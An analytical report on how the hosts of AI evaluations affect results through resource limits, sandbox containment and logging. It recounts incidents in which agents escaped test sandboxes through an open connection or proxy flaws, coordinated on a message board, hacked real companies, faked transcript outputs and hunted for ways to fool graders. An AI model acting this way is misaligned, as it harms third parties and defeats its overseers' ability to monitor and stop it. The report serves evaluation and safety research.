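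A run may be stopped by a different limit from the one the evaluator has in mind. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, allowed agents 12 hours in one setting. But all 15 of the heavy trials that ran their jobs one after another stopped within five seconds of the four-hour mark, because they first reached a separate limit on requests to the sandbox. The researchers had set and reported that limit. An evaluator that rents its sandboxes could hit a similar limit set by the supplier and might mistake it for a limit on the model's ability.

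Suppose a model can solve 120 of a test's 200 tasks if it has enough time, so it would score 60% without a tight limit. If the evaluator rents slower machines and the model runs out of time on 12 of those 120 tasks, it solves 108 and scores 54%. The right model gave the answers, the clock was correct, the grader applied its rules and the log lists the 12 timeouts, so no record is false. But it would be a mistake to read 54% as the share of tasks the model is able to solve.

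Leaving out the timeouts would not fix the score, because the same limit would probably also stop some of the 80 tasks that the model could not solve. If it stopped 40 of them, the evaluator would drop 52 tasks and report 108 out of 148, or 73%, which is further from the true 60% than 54% is. It would be better to rerun the stopped tasks with more time, if the host allows it.

### How much ordinary settings matter

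Anthropic measured the effect of memory and processor limits after noticing that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Its system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the resources specified for the task, while the leaderboard's sandbox supplier let containers exceed them temporarily. Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

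The score was 6 percentage points higher without a resource cap than under strict enforcement. A gap at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time if resources made no difference (p < 0.01). The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 0.5% without a cap.

Between strict enforcement and three times the specified resources, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the change in scores was within the range of chance (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Above three times the specified resources, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the model could use approaches that needed a lot of memory. In one task that required fitting a statistical model, some AI models first installed a large set of data science packages, which used up the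 memory before they wrote any solution code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory available for 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It saw the same trend in its other models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the endpoint was slower at busy times, but it did not measure this.

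The experiment shows that scores are sensitive to resources, but it isn't evidence of manipulation. Anthropic changed the settings on its own system to measure their effect, and the original mismatch came from two reasonable ways of enforcing the same specification. Still, the result suggests that a host acting in bad faith could change a score by a few points without altering the model or the test.

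Other researchers have found effects of similar or greater size. Gupta and colleagues removed both the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and summarized the gain as roughly 5 to 10 points, but their detailed figures for 13 private models range from less than 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4 to almost 12 for GPT-5.2, and average 5.6. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so some of this variation is probably chance. Weaker models may also gain less because they cannot solve the remaining tasks even with unlimited time.

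Buchanan and colleagues studied time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark. More than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with a standard one. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so much of it came from speed rather than ability.

A slow machine may hurt one developer's models more than another's. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, raising the time allowed from half the limit to the full limit added 11.1 points to Claude Fable 5.2's score but only 4.0 to GPT-6 Sol's. Under the shorter limits, typical runs of the GPT models spent 93 to 99% of their time waiting for the model's replies, compared with 32 to 73% for the Claude models. A slow endpoint would therefore probably delay the GPT models more, and a slow sandbox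 would probably delay the Claude models more. A host could bias a comparison between them even while giving every model the same machines.

An evaluator would struggle to notice small effects. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found that a model's score from one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The 6-point fall in the 200-task example would be at the top of that range. Repeating the test would reduce the random variation but would not remove a slowdown that affected every run.

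### Which errors favour the developer

A host that favours the developer would want errors that lower the score on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, because a high score may require the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. It would want errors that raise the score on tests of the safeguards themselves.

Withholding time or attempts can keep an evaluator from finding dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, which the developer would prefer it not to find. A tight time limit makes a model look less capable of a long cyberattack. A low rate limit gives an evaluator fewer attempts to get past the model's safeguards. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of finding at least one way through, but 50 attempts have only a 39% chance, so an evaluator limited to 50 could honestly report that it found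 no weakness.

The owner of the runtime can change a model's test scores by changing its settings. If safety filters stay on during a capability test, the model refuses dangerous tasks and scores low, while the same filters raise its score on safeguard tests. Charnock and colleagues note that some developers report results only with safeguards applied, which can make a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

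The developer's interest is reversed in the coding benchmarks that supply most of the evidence on resources, because companies use high coding scores to attract customers. A friendly host would therefore give those tests fast machines and plenty of memory. A host that competes with the developer would have the opposite preferences and a harder task, because withholding resources would not make a rival's model look more dangerous. To raise a danger score above what the model can really achieve, the host would have to alter the test itself, for example by leaving the solution in the sandbox.

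## Who controls the boundary of a test environment

The host of a sandbox also influences what the model inside it can reach. This matters most in tests of hacking skill, because developers usually run them without the safeguards that ship with a product, which leaves the sandbox as the main barrier between the model and other people's computers. In 2026, models from three developers got into outside organizations' systems during such tests. No company involved has reported that a host let a model out on purpose, and most of the failures came from mistakes about who had secured what.

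### Six controls and who sets them

Isolation separates the programs in a sandbox from other machines and from the machine that runs the sandbox. The host enforces most of this separation through the hypervisor, but the evaluator chooses the type of sandbox. Containers usually give weaker separation than virtual machines because they share an operating system.

Egress rules list the addresses that a sandbox may contact. The evaluator often picks the rules on a settings page, and the host's network enforces them. If a test needs to download software, a package proxy can fetch it from public sites and pass it to the sandbox, which never contacts those sites itself. But the proxy is connected to both the sandbox and the internet, so a model that takes control of the proxy can use it to reach the internet.

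Credentials are the passwords and keys that let a program use a service. A sandbox may hold a credential for the package proxy, and whoever issues it decides whether it allows only downloads or also writing files.

Monitoring relies on two separate records. The evaluator normally has the harness's log of the run, also called a transcript, while the host has records of network connections and of the programs running on its machines.

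Both parties can stop a run, though in different ways. An evaluator that stops the harness prevents the model from sending more commands, but a program the model has already started may keep running until someone shuts down the sandbox.

The table shows the usual division when an evaluator rents its sandboxes, with a mistake that could defeat each control.

| Control | Evaluator's part | Host's part | Mistake that defeats it |
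|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Chooses the type of sandbox | Runs the hypervisor and repairs its flaws | Evaluator expects a virtual machine and gets a container |
| Egress rules | Decides which addresses the test needs | Enforces the rules on its network | Each assumes the other has closed the connection |
| Package proxy | Decides which software the test needs | Often runs and updates the proxy | Evaluator treats the sandbox as offline although the proxy is online |
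| Credentials | Decides which keys to put in the sandbox | Issues keys and limits their use | Evaluator thinks a key only allows downloads |
| Monitoring | Reads transcripts | Reads network and system logs | Each expects the other to raise the alarm |
| Stopping a run | Stops the harness | Shuts down machines or cuts the network | Host takes a real attack for part of the test |

Isolation depends least on what the evaluator and host believe about the setup, because a sound hypervisor separates machines whether or not the evaluator understands it. Egress rules, which govern outbound traffic, depend on those beliefs much more, because an open connection is right for some tests and dangerous for others. If the evaluator thinks a sandbox is offline and the host thinks the evaluator wanted it online, the sandbox can be online without any malfunction to set off an alarm.

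### The Irregular incidents

This kind of mistake affected several developers through one company, Irregular, which tests their models' hacking skills. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, Anthropic began checking whether its model, Claude, had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude reached the internet from or through Irregular's test environment and broke into the systems of three real organizations.

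All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and writes that neither knew about it until the review.

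In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded the target was real.

Anthropic suggests that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had been accurate. That seems plausible for Mythos 5, which wrote in its recorded reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. It seems less plausible for Opus 4.7, which recognized in all four runs that the company was real and continued anyway.

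Trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the test would have revealed the open connection, whatever the model later did. Reading transcripts would have been a poor way to find it. Only six of the 141,006 runs were relevant, so an evaluator who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic lists a check of all internet paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with live monitoring of the logs and a closer review of transcripts or network logs by both companies.

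The earliest of the six runs took place in April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and in August found a fourth incident, which had happened in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The same partner had built that evaluation.

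*Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's own account, concentrates on one scenario, in which the model helps a malicious employee access a medium-sized company's data. Irregular's engineers invented a company name and missed a little-known real domain that matched it. The instructions gave the model the target's address inside Irregular's network, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed there. In a handful, it went to the real domain instead, which it could reach because the environment had internet access.

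Irregular used this scenario for several customers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests. When developers hire the same evaluator, their results are easier to compare, but the evaluator's mistakes affect all of them. Sharing an evaluator also helped here, because Irregular could disable the scenario for every customer after one had raised the problem.

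The two companies' accounts do not fully agree. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, while Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents involved a different one. The matching name explains the attacks by Opus 4.7 and the spread to other developers, but not the harmful package, which needed only an open connection. Irregular also says that most of the problems it found came from internet access controls, which is probably the better description of the common cause.

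Irregular also explains why the connection was hard to recognize as a problem. Some of its tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, so an open connection is not in itself a sign of error. Customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security tools flag most of a model's actions in a hacking test, including the intended ones. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

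Irregular was better placed to close the connection, and Anthropic was responsible for what it told the model. Either could have tested the claim that the sandbox was offline. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible because a developer cannot assume that a supplier has understood its request.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access in a test and recorded 19 actions it had not authorized. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. AISI said that the attempts failed and that no model escaped its sandbox. Although the agents misbehaved, AISI knew where the boundary of the test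 environment was and could watch for anything that crossed it.

### OpenAI's test on its own machines

OpenAI developed the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, ran the evaluation and hosted it, so a misunderstanding between companies cannot explain the attack. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test ran in the company's own research environment. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

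The sandboxes had no direct internet access. They got software through a package proxy that OpenAI hosted, and many of them used the same credential for it. The credential allowed agents to leave files on the proxy, and in May some agents began using these files to exchange messages. In July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the proxy to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

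OpenAI had warnings well before that. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool reported suspicious activity inside the research environment, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the proxy. OpenAI took it offline and found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

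Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Different people at OpenAI held the logs, the alerts and the power to stop the run. Responders had seen the message board in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know in early July that it existed.

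On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a breach, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until July 20, after another alert.

OpenAI has since changed both its barriers and its rules for stopping a test. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, with network controls both at the sandbox and around the wider group of machines. OpenAI is also adding sensors to the host machines and building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

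OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and the June alert came two weeks before the breach but didn't prevent it, so the rule about pausing may matter more than getting a warning earlier.

An outside evaluator in this environment would have been in a weaker position than OpenAI's staff. It might have read the transcripts, but the security alerts would have gone to OpenAI, and only OpenAI could have taken the proxy offline.

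### The rented sandbox on Modal

The agents also ran part of the attack from a sandbox supplied by Modal. One of Modal's customers had put an application online that let anyone run code without a password. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* states that the company's platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". The agents' code ran inside that customer's container, and no other customer's work was affected.

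Modal also says in its statement that it provides the isolation and the tools for authentication, network limits and monitoring, and that the customer decides how to use them. A sandbox does not accept requests from strangers by default, so this customer must have chosen to allow it. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, gave the same explanation in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

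Hugging Face has accepted Modal's account, revising its post to say that the attack had not compromised Modal's infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's technical report says the same. But neither company administers Modal's machines, so their statements probably rely to some extent on Modal's records. No evidence contradicts Modal's statement, and the open application is enough to explain what happened.

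The statement covers only Modal's isolation, which held. The agents still used the sandbox to pass requests to other services because the customer's settings allowed it. An evaluator that rents sandboxes could be truthfully told that the platform is secure even though the evaluator's own egress settings let the model contact anyone.

### METR's investigation

After the attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers study how its agents had behaved. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and almost everything they knew about the incident came from records OpenAI supplied.

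Their two main sources were a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board, many of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also could not question the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

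For the first visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This sample could easily miss agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone. The researchers pointed this out, and for their third visit OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

The researchers then compared the two sources by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although gaps in individual transcripts reduced the share they could read to a little over 90%. This is a good check on whether the transcripts were complete, but a weaker one against an error in both sources, because OpenAI supplied both. The researchers saw no sign that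 OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, and OpenAI attested that it had not.

There was too much material to read by hand, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

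OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they wrote that OpenAI had made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that METR's need for good relations with developers and the wish not to discourage future investigations had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

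On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted a neutral party to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The criticism is partly fair. OpenAI was more generous than the original two-day plan suggested, but OpenAI decided on each extension.

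The investigation's scope limits what we can learn from it about containment. The seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and the test's role. They did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI's account of why its barriers failed therefore rests mainly on its own investigation, with help from advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike, which it had hired to validate key findings.

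According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed a broader inquiry that would also cover whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

### What a transcript can miss

Wijk and colleagues also found a problem that could affect any evaluator who relies on transcripts. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked outputs so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. The known cases were small tests and easy to spot, and the technique left traces because an agent had to take visible steps to set it up. But the researchers could not rule out subtler cases. A separate record from the underlying machine, showing which programs ran and what connections they opened, would help to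 detect such cases, provided that the agents had not reached that machine too.

The host of a test environment usually holds the logs of what crosses its boundary. If the host opens a connection, issues a key with too many permissions or leaves a proxy flaw unfixed, the evaluator may not notice, because the transcript shows the model's commands but not the host's network rules. The model might never try the connection, or a program it started might use it in the background. In either case, the evaluator could report in good faith that the model had stayed inside. To check, the evaluator would need a contractual right to the host's logs and some way to tell whether anyone had edited them.

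METR did an initial scan of its own evaluations for similar incidents and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties (*Our approach to security*, 2026). This is reassuring, but the scan could not detect incidents missing from the records.

The host's logs are also not enough on their own, because a hacking test fills them with activity that looks like an attack, and only someone who knows the task can tell which targets are allowed. OpenAI's responders correctly linked the June alert to a test but let the run continue. An evaluator who knew that ExploitGym gave agents no reason to attack the package proxy might have judged the alert differently.

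A containment failure can also distort the score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, many of which may be impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents found how to produce the text that counted as proof of success without doing the tasks. They thought a grader would also check their method and kept looking for a way to fool it, but the researchers understood that OpenAI had set up no such check. If the agents had submitted their answers, those 198 tasks alone could have raised the score by as much as 22 percentage points, and an evaluator who saw only the results might have mistaken this for a large improvement in hacking skill.

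## Telling the power to influence from actual influence

A host that could have changed a test may never have done so. To compromise a result deliberately, the host must be able to read or alter something that matters to the test, know which activity on its machines is the test, and have a motive to interfere. Someone must then decide to act, and the act must change what the evaluator finds. An accident can compromise a result without any knowledge, motive or decision, since a faulty machine can spoil a test that nobody at the host has heard of.

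| Step | Evidence that would establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reach | Contracts, system designs, lists of who has administrator rights | Whether anyone at the host knew of the test |
| Knowledge | Account records that name the evaluator, or software that recognizes its requests | Whether the host cared about the result |
| Motive | Shareholdings, sales contracts, internal messages about the result | Whether anyone acted |
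| Decision or accident | Change logs, altered code, admissions, fault reports | Whether the finding changed |
| Effect | A repeat of the test on machines the host doesn't control | Who or what caused the change |

### Why one step does not prove the next

Suppose a cloud company owns a fifth of a developer, and an evaluator tests the developer's model on that company's machines. The share register shows a motive, and a system diagram may show that the company's engineers can read the sandbox's memory. But the engineers may not know that the evaluator exists, and the managers who want the investment to do well may have no access to the machines. Deliberate influence requires one person, or people who talk to each other, to have the access, the knowledge and the motive, and records about the company as a whole can't show that they did.

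Tampering and a changed result can also occur separately. A host could relabel ten failed runs that the evaluator was going to exclude anyway, which would not change the result. If the evaluator repeated a test on other machines and got a score 6 points higher, that would be good evidence that the host's machines affected the score, but ordinary limits on time and memory can cause a gap of that size without anyone intending it.

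Tampering can still be unlikely even when the host had the ability, knowledge and motive to do it. As an invented example, suppose the host is certainly able to tamper. There is a 50% chance that someone there knows about the test, a 40% chance that a person who knows also has a strong enough motive, and a 10% chance that a person with the ability, knowledge and motive tampers. The chance of tampering is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. If the evaluator proves that someone at the host knew about the test, the chance rises to 4%, and if the evaluator also proves motive, it rises to 10%.

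### Volkswagen's emissions software

Investigators found evidence for all five steps in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen wrote the software that controlled its cars' emissions, so it had the reach. US regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, using published sequences of speeds. The software recognized those sequences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

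Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine in 2006 and realized that it could not meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough customers. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty* describes a plea agreement in which an engineer named Liang admitted that he and others then designed software to cheat the tests. The company also pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars involved at about 590,000, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

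At first, outsiders had evidence only of the software's effect. In March 2014, West Virginia University published a study that found substantially different emissions from some Volkswagen cars on the road and on the dynamometer, but did not explain the difference. The first affected cars were from model year 2009, so the software had escaped notice for about five years. According to the court filings, Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators data that pointed to innocent mechanical problems. Also in 2014, the company made the software better at recognizing tests, through an update it presented as a fix for durability and emissions problems.

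The road test worked because Volkswagen controlled the cars but not the road. An evaluator can try something similar by repeating a test on someone else's machines. But admissions proved that Volkswagen had intended the difference, and an evaluator cannot compel those. Volkswagen had also built the product under test, which made it more like a developer that runs its own endpoint than a cloud company.

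### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The evidence about OpenAI and FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with OpenAI's money, shows only a motive for influence. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

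OpenAI could therefore have trained a model on the answers. It also knew exactly what the test contained and had a commercial interest in a high score. In December 2024 it claimed that its o3 model solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch AI's own test in April 2025 gave o3 a score of about 10%. Both the model and the test differed between the two measurements, so the gap is not evidence of cheating.

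The evidence about OpenAI's conduct consists mostly of assurances. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems.

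Those 50 problems are a sensible way to look for an effect. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI held, training on the solutions would be a likely explanation. But OpenAI receives the text of the 50 problems and could hire mathematicians to solve them. The sample is also small. If a model scored about 25% overall, its scores on the 50 problems and the other 250 would have to differ by roughly 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The comparison could therefore expose wholesale memorization but would probably miss a gain of 5 points.

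OpenAI did influence when the public learned of its role. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the test in November 2024 but received it only ahead of OpenAI's o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. The delay doesn't affect the accuracy of any score, but readers of the first announcement lacked a fact they needed to judge the test's independence. Epoch AI now discloses the arrangement, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the corrected 2026 version of the test, still lists OpenAI as a funder with exclusive access to some of the problems.

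### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

There is evidence that developers used an advantage on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, but the size of the effect is disputed. Visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

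*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and were then free to publish only one version's score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

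Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if no version is really better. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it includes some luck. If a developer tests *N* versions and their estimated scores are β̂<sub>1</sub>, …, β̂<sub>N</sub>, the expected value of the highest estimate is greater than the expected value of a single one:

E[max(β̂<sub>1</sub>, …, β̂<sub>N</sub>)] > E[β̂<sub>k</sub>], for *N* ≥ 2

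Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them on the leaderboard. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also pointed out that the two copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, about 20 points each way, and so were not meaningfully different.

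The last point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes the luckier of two equal scores still gains from the luck. If LMArena uses the usual 95% margins, publishing the best of 27 identical copies would inflate the first score by about 20 points. LMArena's better answer is that voting continues after release and new votes gradually remove the luck. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to fall towards zero. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had received 2,000 new votes. The lasting inflation is therefore probably small for a popular model, though a company may get most of its publicity in the first days.

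LMArena was also right to criticize the simulation behind the largest claimed gains. Singh and colleagues chose how widely the simulated models varied, and this choice determines the size of the gain. Their results are also inconsistent, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not show that Meta picked the highest. They did establish that companies had the opportunity to do this and tested privately on a large scale. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, complained that LMArena's first public reply did not address the unpublished scores. Publishing all of them would show whether Meta picked its highest-scoring version.

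The study also found that a developer that connects its own endpoint to the site receives every prompt visitors send to its model. A developer whose model runs on a third party's machines can often get only the public data, or ask the site for 20% of the data that involves its model. To test whether such prompts are useful, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Increasing that data from zero to 70% of the training mix raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the live site. The experiment suggests that whoever runs the endpoint can gain from the prompts it receives, but it isn't evidence that a particular company did.

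### What a lack of cases against cloud companies would show

Volkswagen built the product under test, OpenAI owned the questions, and the developers on Chatbot Arena chose which model to release. These three cases show that companies can use control over a test to their advantage, but none involves a cloud host, so they don't show how often cloud companies do this.

If nobody had ever caught a cloud company altering an independent AI evaluation, that would be weak evidence that it never happens, since few evaluators could detect it. Suppose hosts tampered with 1% of evaluations, and evaluators had a 5% chance of noticing each case. Over 200 evaluations, there would be a 90% chance that nobody noticed any tampering. If evaluators could detect 80% of cases, that chance would fall to about 20%, so finding nothing would be much stronger evidence. Even then, an evaluator that noticed something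 might not publish it, especially if it hoped to renew its access.

### What happened when polluters chose their auditors

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how common hidden misreporting can become when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 factories and worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for them.

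The 233 factories in the treatment group could no longer pick their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was often too little to cover the cost of the measurements. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings in the treatment group. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

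Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the other 240 factories, without warning their auditors. Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For particles in the air, the auditors reported 93% of readings as legal, but only 41% of the repeat measurements were. Many of the auditors' figures clustered just below the limit. The repeat measurements did not, so the auditors had probably made up many of their numbers.

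The new arrangements reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring auditors who were more honest. The factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from the random assignment, the central payment, the repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy. They thought the parts depended on each other. Higher pay without checks, for example, would leave a factory free to bribe its auditor.

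The experiment matters most for evaluators that a developer selects, pays or supplies with free computing. Even for these evaluators, we can't use it to estimate how often they misreport. Gujarat's auditors competed on price and the regulator barely reviewed their reports, while many AI evaluators publish their methods and depend on their reputation among other researchers. The experiment is less relevant to an unconnected cloud company, which rents machines to the evaluator but doesn't choose it. It also shows that written rules may not be enough. Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors and limited how many years they could serve the same factory, yet false reports were common until someone repeated the measurements.

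Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund for AI like Gujarat's. AI companies would pay into it, and the fund would select and pay the evaluators. This would give a developer less control over an evaluator's income, but the evaluator might still run its tests on the developer's machines.

A conflict of interest can also affect a result without dishonesty. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post about companies that both sell training data to developers and rank their models, simulated two such companies, with GPT-4o standing in for the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of the other. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two new models' replies to 805 other requests. Claude chose the model trained on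 its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o chose that model 49% of the time. This difference arose without anyone leaking questions or altering scores. An evaluator that uses a developer's model as its grader could face a similar bias.

### How much one check should change a suspicion

Few evaluators will have the kind of proof that prosecutors obtained from Volkswagen. They are more likely to have a check that sometimes raises an alarm, such as a comparison of scores from two hosts. How seriously to take an alarm depends on how likely tampering was beforehand and how often the check is wrong.

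Take the invented 2% from earlier as the starting probability. Suppose the check catches 80% of tampering and gives a false alarm in 5% of honest evaluations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

P(tampering | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 25%

P(tampering | clean result) = (0.20 × 0.02) / (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.4%

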